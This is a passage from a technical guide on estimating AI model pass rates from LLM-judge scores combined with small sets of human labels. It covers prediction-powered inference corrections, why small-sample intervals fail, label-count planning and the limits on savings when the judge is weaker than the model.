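Their experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from correcting the scale. They used public evaluator models that return continuous scores, with 100 human labels at a time, to estimate how often people preferred each of several language models. With the plain difference correction, the mean squared error was 0.495, a typical error of about 70 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for human labels alone. The straight-line fit avoided this large error, but its mean squared error was only 2.4% lower than that of human labels alone. On a second benchmark, about which of two answers was correct, the reduction was 9.8%. Isotonic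 regression was not consistently better than the straight line on these benchmarks.

A score can be on the wrong scale and still be informative. When ArmoRM, one of the evaluators, scored answers to mathematics problems, 8% of the answers in the lowest of twelve score bands were correct, compared with 92% in the highest. Fitting a curve to 100 labels more than halved the squared error of the predictions for individual answers.

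Software can undo some of the benefit of tuning. According to van der Laan and van der Laan, the official PPI package, ppi_py, restricts the weight to between 0 and 1. This does no harm with pass/fail verdicts from a judge that beats chance, since the best weight is already in that range. But if people score outputs from 0 to 100 and a perfect judge scores the same outputs from 0 to 10, the best weight is close to 10. With the weight capped at 1, the correction removes only 19% of the variance, even with an unlimited judge-only set.

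Angelopoulos and colleagues say in *PPI++* that the cap usually makes no material difference, and that estimating an average doesn't require it. Van der Laan and van der Laan found that the uncapped version had the lower error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size. A team can avoid the problem by putting the judge's scores on the human scale first, or by fitting the straight line itself.

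### How the corrections perform in tests

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on simulated pass/fail data. Each test had 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%. They ran every combination 1,000 times and built 90% intervals.

The raw judge score had poor coverage except where its two kinds of error cancelled out. All the corrected intervals had coverage near or above 90%. The tuned correction and the averages by verdict gave almost identical intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than those of the plain difference correction. With a judge at 60% on both measures, the error-rate correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones. That correction was also visibly biased with 20 labels, which may include only two or three outputs of the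 rarer kind.

The advantage of tuning is large here because the simulated judges are weak and many of the true rates are far from 50%. With 200 labels, a true rate of 10% and a judge at 60% on both measures, the tuned interval is 48% narrower than the plain one, according to the variance formulas. With a true rate of 50% and a judge at 80%, it is only 14% narrower. In the first case, the human labels alone do almost as well as the tuned correction, so tuning mainly keeps a bad judge from widening the interval.

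The same researchers then used real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the comparisons served as the labelled sample.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | – | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tuned correction, averages by verdict, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points | Close to 90% |
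| Difference correction | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| Error-rate correction | 76 to 96 points | 100% |

The raw score's coverage was 0% for GPT-4o-mini on the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for both judges on the comparison with Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's errors nearly cancelled on the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so coverage there was almost perfect. A team with only the judge's scores could not have told these cases apart. The error-rate correction's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered most of the scale from 0% to 100% and were too wide to show much about which model people prefer.

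The tuned intervals look good mainly in comparison with the alternatives in the table. Ten percent of the data is 41 to 49 human votes, which by the usual formula give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide on their own, so the judges added little or no precision. Their estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so their squared correlation was at most about 0.2. These results are good evidence for preferring the tuned correction to the error-rate correction, but they don't show that either judge reduced the number of human labels needed.

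### Which correction to use

When the labelled sample is a random draw from the same population as the judge-only set, the tuned difference correction is the best default for pass/fail verdicts. Averaging the human labels within each judge verdict gives the same precision, and a team can do it in a spreadsheet. The error-rate correction is never more efficient in this situation, but it is more tolerant of a labelled sample with an unusual pass rate.

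The plain difference correction is still useful when a team wants to decide every step of the analysis before seeing any labels. It requires no estimated weight and is exactly unbiased. If the judge almost always agrees with people, it loses little precision, because the best weight is close to 1.

For ratings, the tuned correction is again a sensible starting point if the software doesn't cap the weight. Separate averages for each rating are worth trying if a plot of the labelled sample shows a clear bend and every rating has enough labels. A pass rate estimated from forty labels has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, so a ten-point scale needs several hundred labels before ten separate averages are stable. Isotonic regression suits continuous scores that rise unevenly with human labels, but with few labels its intervals tend to be too narrow and the straight line is safer.

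## What goes wrong when there are few human labels

The intervals for the difference corrections extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. This works if the estimate is roughly normally distributed and the standard error, calculated from the same labels, is close to its true value. Both conditions hold with 200 labels and a pass rate near 60%. They fail with 20 labels, or when only one output in fifty is bad, and tuning the judge's weight on so few labels adds more error.

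### Why the usual interval breaks down

Suppose people label 50 outputs from a model that truly fails 2% of the time. The chance that the sample contains no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it contains none, the conventional interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it contains one, two or three, the interval extends below zero.

The estimate and its standard error go wrong together. A sample with unusually few failures makes both too small, so the interval is narrow just when the estimate is too low. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of the conventional 95% interval from human labels alone:

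| Human labels | Coverage at a true pass rate of 60% | Coverage at a true failure rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 33% |
| 50 | 94% | 64% |
| 100 | 95% | 87% |
| 200 | 95% | 91% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |

The conventional interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples are approximately normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this interval works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, simulated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the process five times. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, averaged over all accuracies. Most of the shortfall comes from accuracies near 0% and 100%, as the table shows. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact sample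 size at which the conventional interval becomes safe.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also did poorly. It draws many new samples from the existing labels, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the interval. If the 50 labels contain no failures, none of the new samples do either, so the interval again has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, after finding that nearly all versions were too narrow.

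The problem is worse when labels come in groups. In simulations with grouped questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors also had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own pass rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions exactly.

### Better intervals for human labels alone

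For pass/fail labels, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts with every pass rate equally likely. After S passes in m labels, the pass rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + m − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. With no failures in 50 labels, both methods give an upper limit of about 7% for the failure rate.

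The Bayesian interval did well in the simulation partly because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When they used other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the conventional interval's.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, needs no such assumption. It uses binomial probabilities directly, and its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. It is usually wider than necessary, but this is often acceptable for a safety claim, where understating the failure rate is worse than overstating it.

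A team that only wants an upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. With no failures in m labels, the limit is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

(1 − limit)ᵐ = 0.05, so limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

If 50 labels show no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. The approximation 3/m, where m is the number of labels, puts this limit at 6%. One failure in 50 raises the limit to 9.1%, and two raise it to 12.1%. These limits assume that the labels are independent and come from a random sample.

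Average ratings need something else, because they are not simple counts. For scores between 0 and 1, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends an interval on the logit scale, which replaces a score p by ln(p / (1 − p)). Distances near 0 and 1 become longer on this scale, so the interval is lopsided after conversion back and can't pass either end. Suppose 20 outputs have an average score of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05:

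1. The logit of 0.90 is 2.20.
2. The standard error on the logit scale is 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.56.
3. With 20 labels, the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in the standard error itself. The interval runs from 1.03 to 3.36.
4. Converted back, it runs from 0.74 to 0.97. The conventional interval runs from 0.80 to 1.00.

This method fails if the average is exactly 0 or 1, and it can't correct a standard error that is too small to begin with.

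### When the judge makes no mistakes in the sample

The zero-width problem also occurs, less obviously, when the judge agrees with people on every labelled output. All the human-minus-judge differences are then zero, so the difference correction treats the judge as perfect. If this happened with 50 labels and the judge passed 68% of the other 1,800 outputs, the corrected interval would be 68% ± 2.2 points, the same as the conventional interval for an uncorrected judge. Yet 50 matching verdicts are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 5.8%. If all of those disagreements were wrong passes, the true pass rate would be about 62%.

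More judge scores would make this interval less reliable. With 18,000 scores it would shrink to ±0.7 points, but the evidence about the judge would still come from the same 50 labels. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) formally explains this kind of "coverage decay", which occurs when the judge-only set grows while the labelled sample stays the same size.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests, as a stopgap, adding two invented outputs to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing the addition. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels now have some variance. In this example, the margin grows from ±2.2 to ±5.8 points.

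### What tuning the weight costs

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced PPI++, the tuned difference correction, and wrote that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this improvement is guaranteed only for large samples. The team has to estimate the best weight from its few labels, and if the estimate is wrong, the correction adds noise.

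The researchers analysed two versions. In the usual version, the same m labels set the weight and produce the estimate. Cross-fitting keeps these jobs apart:

1. Split the labels at random into two halves.
2. Calculate the weight from one half and use it to correct the estimate from the other half.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two estimates.

For normally distributed scores and an unlimited judge-only set, the variance is

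V(human) / m × ( 1 + (1 − (c × m − 2) × squared correlation) / (c × m − 1) )

with c = 1 for the usual version and c = ½ for cross-fitting. The corrected estimate beats human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(m − 2), or 1/√(m/2 − 2) with cross-fitting:

| Human labels | Minimum correlation, same labels used twice | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
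| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A finite judge-only set raises these thresholds slightly. With 20 labels and 1,800 judge-only outputs, the first one is still 0.24.

When the judge's scores are unrelated to the human labels, the formula loses only as much precision as throwing away one label would, or two with cross-fitting. The possible gain is larger. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.62, as in the running example, 20 labels would be worth about 29, or 26 with cross-fitting, rather than the 33 that the large-sample formula gives.

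The gain from a useful judge shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the loss from estimating the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/m². If the judge's scores have any correlation with the human labels, the gain therefore exceeds the loss once m is large enough. With no correlation there is no gain, but the loss approaches zero as m grows. The original claim is correct in the large-sample limit, if "improve" includes a tie.

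#### Rare failures need far more labels than the thresholds suggest

Pass/fail labels are not normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for cross-fitting that applies to any kind of score. At the running example's true rate of about 60%, the exact formula gives a slightly smaller variance than the formula for normal data, making 20 labels equivalent to 28.

At a failure rate of 2%, the same judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, has a correlation of 0.27 with the human labels. The threshold for normal scores suggests that cross-fitting would help from about 33 labels, but the exact formula puts the break-even point at about 165. With 50 labels, the cross-fitted estimate has a variance about 16% higher than the estimate from human labels alone. A sample of 50 contains one failure on average, so the estimated covariance depends almost entirely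 on whether the judge flagged it.

On real data, it also took more labels than the simple thresholds suggest before predictions improved the estimate. Mani and colleagues used one of the original PPI datasets, with predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At that correlation, the thresholds suggest that predictions should help from 4 labels, or from 8 with cross-fitting. In the experiment, they began to help at about 10 labels, or about 20 with cross-fitting.

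A team can check which method is best for its own case before paying for labels. For pass/fail data, the exact formula requires guesses for three numbers: the judge's pass rate and the shares of its passes and of its fails that people would confirm. In one illustration, no method was best for every plausible set of guesses with 20 labels, but cross-fitting was with 50.

### Why the reported interval narrows anyway

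A team can't detect this loss from its own output, because the tuned interval usually looks better than the human-only one. The usual calculation treats the estimated weight as if it had been known in advance, which makes the reported variance

( V(human) − Cov² / V(judge) ) / m

with V(human) and Cov estimated from the labels. A square divided by a variance can't be negative, so the reported variance can never exceed that of the human labels alone.

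Even a useless judge will match 20 labels slightly better or worse than chance, and the formula treats either difference as information. As a result, the reported variance is about 5% too low on average. For normally distributed scores, the true variance is about 5% higher than it would be without the judge.

Those errors are modest, but a good judge can make the interval less reliable than a useless judge would. The reported variance is the difference between two noisy estimates. When the judge explains most of the variation in the labels, this difference is small, so the same noise is larger relative to it. On the AlphaFold data, tuned intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than cross-fitted intervals or intervals from human labels alone.

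*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found the same pattern when testing whether one system is better than another. Its simulations used 20 labelled and 800 judge-only outputs and compared two equally good systems, so a test with a 5% error rate should have found a difference in 5% of runs. With normally distributed scores, the tuned test found one in 7.2% of runs when the correlation between judge and human scores was 0.3, and in 10.4% when it was 0.7. With more extreme scores and a correlation of 0.7, it found one in 12.3%. A version given the true variances and covariance stayed between 4.1% and 5.2%, so most of the excess came from estimating them.

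### Ways to keep the corrected interval honest

Cross-fitting makes the estimate exactly unbiased and keeps a weight from overfitting the labels it is applied to. It requires only a random labelled sample. When the researchers made the AlphaFold predictions noisier, the cross-fitted intervals became wide enough to match the coverage of intervals from human labels alone, while the usual tuned intervals still fell short. But the cross-fitted estimates tended to be less accurate than the usual tuned ones. Cross-fitting also doesn't help when the labelled sample contains no failures.

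Another option is to fix the weight before seeing the labels, based on a pilot or earlier work with the judge. The ordinary variance formula then applies, because the weight really is known. The risk is choosing badly. The table shows what 20 labels would be worth for normally distributed scores, an unlimited judge-only set and judge scores that vary as much as in the running example:

| Method | Squared correlation 0.39 | Useless judge |
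|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20 | 20 |
| Best weight, if the team knew it | 33 | 20 |
| Weight fixed in advance at 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
| Weight tuned on the same labels | 29 | 19 |
| Cross-fitting | 26 | 18 |

A weight of 0.5 is close to the best for this judge, so using it loses almost nothing. With a useless judge, the same weight wastes four labels. A fixed weight is therefore attractive when a team has good reason to trust the judge on this kind of output. Otherwise, tuning the weight is safer.

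The evalstats software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value and adds the weight's uncertainty to the interval. It does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, a minimum that is partly a judgment call, and it recommends at least 30. Its intervals came close to their target coverage in the developer's simulations, which used sample sizes from 15 to 1,000.

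#### Bayesian versions

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the variance formulas with simulation. For pass/fail verdicts, its "chain rule" estimate uses three unknown shares: how often the judge passes an output, how often people pass what the judge passes, and how often people pass what the judge fails. The method gives each share a Beta distribution based on the counts and draws 10,000 values from each. It then computes a pass rate from each set of draws by weighting the two human pass rates by how often the judge passes and fails outputs, as in averaging the human labels by verdict. The interval is the middle 95% of these pass rates, and it is more reliable than the usual interval when counts are small. In the example with 50 matching verdicts, where the judge passes 34 of the labelled outputs and 68% of the other 1,800, the margin is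 about ±4 points instead of ±2.2.

The improvement comes from treating each share as a proportion. When Hofer and colleagues applied the Bayesian approach to the plain difference correction, the intervals were almost identical to the classical ones. They deliberately chose weak starting assumptions, but with very few labels even a weak assumption affects the result. In this example the sample contained no mistakes, so all of the ±4 points beyond the judge's sampling error come from the assumption.

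Later methods put more information into the starting assumptions. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) lets a team state in advance how accurate it expects the predictions to be. The interval improves on ordinary PPI if the observed accuracy is plausible under that expectation, and the method keeps PPI's coverage guarantee even if the expectation is wrong. That guarantee doesn't by itself solve the problems of a tiny sample. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) builds the starting assumption from the predictions, with a setting for how much they count. A team has to justify that setting, because giving the predictions a lot of weight lets a biased judge influence the answer.

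#### A permutation test

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* offers a test that avoids the normal approximation. It applies when people and the judge have scored two systems' outputs for the same prompts:

1. For each prompt, subtract one system's score from the other's, separately for the human and judge scores.
2. Subtract the average judge difference from every judge difference, so that a judge's general preference for one system doesn't count.
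3. Calculate the tuned estimate of the human difference.
4. For each prompt, flip the signs of both differences or leave both alone, at random. Recalculate the estimate, including the weight.
5. Repeat step 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the real one.

Recalculating the weight each time includes the noise from tuning in the random results. In the simulations with 20 labels, the test declared a false winner in 4.8% to 5.1% of runs. It detected real differences less often than the tuned test based on the normal distribution, especially with few labels. However, some of that other test's advantage came from declaring winners too easily.

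The permutation test assumes that the pairs of human and judge differences are spread symmetrically around their averages. Pass/fail verdicts can violate this because their differences can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the judge favours one system, subtracting an average of, say, 0.1 leaves −1.1, −0.1 and 0.9, which aren't symmetric. The simulations of false winners used continuous scores, so they don't show how much this matters. The test also gives a p-value for a comparison but no confidence interval for a single model's pass rate.

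### What different numbers of labels can support

The table below uses human labels alone, with Wilson intervals for the pass rate and exact two-sided intervals for the failure rate. Adding scores from the judge in the running example would make the pass-rate intervals about a fifth narrower at 200 labels. The scores would hardly change the failure-rate intervals, because their squared correlation with the human labels is only 0.07 when 2% of outputs fail. At that failure rate, a sample of 20 contains no failures two times out of three, so the first row assumes none.

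| Human labels | Interval if people pass 60% | What it supports | Interval if people fail about 2% | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | More than a third pass, but not that most do | 0% to 17% (0 failures) | Fewer than one in five fail, but not fewer than one in ten |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | More than 45% pass, but still not that most do | 0.1% to 11% (1 failure) | Some outputs fail, but the rate could still exceed 10% |
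| 100 | 50% to 69% | Most pass, but only just | 0.2% to 7.0% (2 failures) | A rate below 10%, but not below 5% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | Most pass, but not whether the rate is 55% or 65% | 0.5% to 5.0% (4 failures) | A rate below 6%, but not quite below 5% |
| 500 | 56% to 64% | A rate within about four points, but not a two-point change | 1.0% to 3.6% (10 failures) | A rate below 4%, but not whether it is 1.5% or 3% |

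## How many outputs people should label, and which ones

A team that knows how precise its result has to be can calculate how many human labels it needs before paying for any. It sets the margin of error and solves the variance formulas for the number of labels. Which outputs people label also matters, most of all when failures are rare.

### From a target margin to a number of labels

A 95% margin of h requires a standard error of h / 1.96. For human labels alone, the squared standard error is V / m, where V is the variance of a single label. Solving for m gives

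m = 1.96² × V / h²

For pass/fail labels, V is p(1 − p), where p is the true pass rate. People pass 60% of outputs in the running example, so V is 0.24 and a margin of ±5 points requires 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025 ≈ 369 labels. A team that doesn't know the true rate can use V = 0.25, the largest possible value, which raises the number to 385.

With a very large judge-only set, the tuned difference correction multiplies the variance by one minus the squared correlation, and the number of labels falls in the same proportion:

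m = 1.96² × V × (1 − squared correlation) / h²

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: a judge cuts the labels needed by about its squared correlation with the human labels. The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.385, so it saves 38.5% of the labels. With a limited judge-only set of n outputs, the saving is smaller. Writing S for h / 1.96, the exact number is

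m = ( V − S²n + √( (V − S²n)² + 4S²nV × (1 − squared correlation) ) ) / (2S²)

| Target margin | People alone | With the judge, very large judge-only set | With the judge, 1,800 judge-only outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 57 | 58 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 227 | 244 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 630 | 746 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many human labels, with or without a judge. The size of the judge-only set matters only when it isn't much larger than the labelled sample. In simulations with 50 labels, Chen and colleagues found that 10 to 20 judge-only outputs per label gave most of the benefit.

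These numbers apply when labels are independent and the team already knows the best weight for the judge. If labels come in groups, the team multiplies the numbers by the design effect, so a design effect of 2.2 raises the number of labels needed from 227 to about 500. Estimating the weight from the same labels adds about two labels to the 57 and hardly changes the larger numbers.

#### Planning a test

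A margin of ±5 points is too wide to reliably detect a true difference of five points between a pass rate and a reference value, such as a contractual minimum of 55%. The estimate is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, so the interval would exclude the reference value only about half the time.

The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a true difference d and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is

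m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V × (1 − squared correlation) / d²

The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 1.28 in its place would set it at 90%. With a true rate of 60% and a very large judge-only set, the running example needs:

| True difference from the reference | People alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 189 | 116 |
| 5 points | 753 | 463 |
| 3 points | 2,091 | 1,286 |

Chen and colleagues checked such formulas by simulation. In one case with normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.7 and 5,000 unlabelled items, the planned number of labels was 197 with human labels alone, 123 with the plain difference correction and 102 with the tuned one. With 102 labels, the tuned test detected the difference in 80.4% of 5,000 simulated studies, even though it had to estimate its weight.

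The formulas overestimate power for very small samples. With 20 labels and a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the predicted power was about 10% too high. Chen and colleagues found the approximation least accurate below about 25 labels, and strongly skewed scores made it worse.

### Estimating the saving in advance

If a team has a rough idea of the judge's error rates, it can calculate the squared correlation without any new labels. With θ for the true rate, J for Youden's J and r for the expected raw score,

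squared correlation = θ × (1 − θ) × J² / ( r × (1 − r) )

The same judge saves very different shares of the labels at different true rates:

| Judge | People pass 60% | People pass 90% | People pass 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | 39% | 24% | 7% |
| Sensitivity and specificity 80% | 35% | 17% | 4% |
| Sensitivity and specificity 95% | 80% | 61% | 25% |

Even the excellent judge in the last row reduces the number of human labels needed by only a quarter when 2% of outputs fail. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so most of the outputs the judge marks as failing are actually good.

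Three medical datasets that Chen and colleagues analysed show the same range. One was used to estimate the share of skin images that show melanoma, which was 1.8%. An image model that distinguished images with melanoma from those without it fairly well reduced the planned number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. For estimating average blood pressure, a model with a squared correlation of 0.26 reduced the number from 187 to 142.

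The third dataset shows that a small unlabelled set increases the number of labels needed. A model that distinguished two types of pancreas cell had a squared correlation of 0.98, which by the rule of thumb would cut the number of labels from 785 to about 13. With only 500 unlabelled cells, the plan still required 306 labels.

For ratings, a judge's documentation may report R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's raw scores explain. R² can't exceed the squared correlation, so using it in the formula instead will, if anything, overestimate the number of labels needed.

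#### What a pilot can tell

Because published error rates may not hold on a new task, a team can run a pilot, in which people label a small random sample first. But a small pilot measures the correlation poorly. With counts in the proportions of the running example, the estimated correlation of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.80 / √(pilot size):

| Pilot labels | 95% interval for the squared correlation | Labels this implies for ±5 points |
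|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 to 0.71 | 110 to 310 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.60 | 150 to 290 |
| 200 | 0.26 to 0.53 | 170 to 270 |

A pilot of 50 labels can therefore show that a judge is probably worth using, but not whether it will reduce the labeling by a lot or a little. If missing the target margin would be a serious problem, the team should plan with a value near the bottom of the interval. With 50 pilot labels, that means about 310 labels, not many fewer than the 369 needed without a judge. When failures are rare, the pilot may contain none, and then it provides almost no information about the correlation.

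The pilot labels can count towards the final total if they come from a random sample and neither the rubric nor the judge changes afterwards. The team should set that total once, after the pilot. If it keeps labelling until the interval looks narrow enough, it will tend to stop when the judge happens to have done well, and the interval will be too narrow.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

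Teams most want to use fewer human labels when evaluating new models, whose outputs may take experts to assess. These models may also be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a model is better than the judge, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

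- People and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts.
- People label a random sample.
- The correction uses only the labels and verdicts, without other features of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half the outputs, but no more often than people pass the model's outputs.

Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to express that the judge is "no more accurate than the model". They treat the judge's agreement with people as its accuracy, and the true rate as the model's accuracy. The two accuracies are directly comparable for yes/no questions with a known answer, where the judge marks the model's answers by comparing them with the judge's own answers. For other tasks the comparison is an analogy, which they limit to tasks where judging and performing are about equally hard.

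Even a fairly accurate judge can meet this condition. The theorem covers any judge that agrees with people no more often than a judge that passes everything would. If people pass 95% of a model's outputs, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agrees with them only 90% of the time, so the theorem covers it. Using that judge would save about 25% of the labels.

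#### Why the limit is one half

The proof has two parts. One shows that the tuned difference correction has the smallest variance any unbiased method can reach with these data, so the squared correlation determines the best possible saving. The other limits the squared correlation. Its argument is easiest to follow in the version that also allows a judge to give probabilities:

1. Replace each verdict with the share of outputs that people pass among those with that verdict. Call this share s. Within the group, the human labels have variance s × (1 − s), which the judge cannot explain.
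2. Suppose the judge now guessed "pass" with probability s. It would disagree with people in 2 × s × (1 − s) of cases, so the unexplained variance is half the disagreement rate.
3. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails, the disagreement rate is at least 1 − θ. The unexplained variance is then at least (1 − θ) / 2.
4. The total variance of the human labels is θ × (1 − θ). The unexplained share is therefore at least 1 / (2θ), which is never less than one half.

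Dorner and colleagues also show that if the original verdicts meet the agreement condition, the probabilities that replace them meet it too.

The last step implies a stricter limit for most models. Each label combined with the judge's scores can replace at most 2θ labels used alone, so a judge covered by the theorem can save at most 17% of the labels when people pass 60% of outputs, and 37.5% when they pass 80%. The saving can approach one half only if the model passes almost everything. It also requires an unusual judge that catches every bad output and wrongly fails about as many good outputs as there are bad ones.

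#### How a stronger judge escapes

If the judge's error rate is a fraction e of the model's failure rate, the same argument raises the limit to 2 / e, or more precisely 2θ / e. In the running example, the model fails 40% of the time (θ = 0.6) and the judge disagrees with people on 18% of outputs, so e is 0.45. Each human label used with the judge could therefore be worth up to 2.7 labels used alone. The actual figure is 1 / (1 − 0.385), or about 1.6, so even a judge well outside the theorem's conditions can save less than half of the labels.

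Some current judges do better. Claude Opus 4.8 reaches a squared correlation of about 0.63 on Sun and colleagues' computer-use agents, which would make each human label worth about 2.7 labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings in labels when checking a result is easier than producing it, as with checking whether an agent has booked the right flight. They also expect larger savings when the judge is a specialised evaluator with plenty of training data, or a strong model grading weaker ones.

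High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that the team will need fewer human labels, even if the judge's average score is exactly right. If people pass 95% of outputs and the judge passes a random 95%, they agree 90.5% of the time, but the squared correlation is zero, so the judge's verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed. Without human labels, the team also can't know that the judge's average score is right.

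Youden's J is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge better than chance, the squared correlation lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J. In the running example, these limits are 0.35 and 0.60, and the squared correlation is 0.385, near the lower limit. It was also near the lower limit in their experiments, so that limit is a reasonable planning figure.

### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 to measure how much a judge could reduce the number of labels needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the judge answered each question itself and marked the evaluated model correct if their answers matched. This reduced the labels needed by less than half, often far less, in every case except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

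That experiment is a hard test for a judge because judging an answer takes exactly as much knowledge as answering the question. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no questions, using a weaker model to judge a stronger one saves at most 11% of the labels if the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is.

When GPT-4 compared six models' answers on MT-Bench conversations, the savings in human labels were close to half for some models but below half for all of them. The analysis left out every comparison that experts or GPT-4 called a tie, which probably made the judge look more useful.

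Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answers always helped on MMLU. With probabilities, the saving in labels was slightly more than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate. The saving stayed below half when the judged model was about as strong as the judge or stronger.

Savings were also modest in several other studies that corrected language-model judges, including *AutoEval Done Right* by Boyeau and colleagues (2024). According to a summary by Dorner and colleagues, the corrections rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, and never by 100%. This means they rarely saved more than a third of the labels, and always less than half.

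| Source | What was scored | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues, 2018 | Summaries and answers, with older automatic metrics | 7–13% of the cost |
| Studies summarised by Dorner and colleagues | Various tasks, with language-model judges | Rarely above 33%, always below 50% |
| Dorner and colleagues | MMLU and MT-Bench | Below 50%, except for strong judges on weaker models |
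| *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* | Differences between translation systems | 9–19% with the best metric |

The last row uses data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which collects human ratings of many systems each year. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* calculates the saving ratio by squaring the correlation between human and metric score differences for each pair of systems, then averaging over pairs. The best metric on each of five datasets had a ratio between 0.09 and 0.19. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, had a ratio of 0.014 or less on four of the five. On English–Chinese, a judge based on GPT-4 had a ratio of 0.09, about half that of the best specialised metric.

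These ratios apply to differences between systems, and the saving for a single system's score can be larger. On English–German, the best metric had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings within each system, which implies a saving of about 29% for a single score, compared with 16% for differences. On English–Chinese, the saving is about 16% for a single score and 19% for differences.

The researchers also tested whether the ratios predict real savings. They resampled the data to find the smallest number of labels that gave 80% power, with and without each metric. Across metrics, the correlation between the saving ratio and the total number of labels saved ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence for using the ratio to choose a metric, but weaker evidence about the size of the saving, because the test left out pairs of systems too similar for human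 labels alone to reach 80% power.

### Labelling some groups more heavily

All these savings assume that every output has the same chance of receiving a human label. A team can often do better by choosing the chances deliberately. The simplest way is stratified sampling, which Fisch and colleagues combined with PPI in 2024:

1. Sort all outputs into groups, or strata, using information available for every output, such as the task type or the judge's verdict.
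2. Decide how many labels each group gets, and draw that many at random within it.
3. Record each group's size and its number of labels.
4. Estimate the pass rate in each group, with a judge correction if the judge's scores vary within the group.
5. Average the group estimates, weighting each by the group's share of all outputs.

The variance is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of outputs times the standard deviation of the human labels in that group. If the estimate also uses the judge's scores, the standard deviation should be of the part of the human labels that the scores don't explain.

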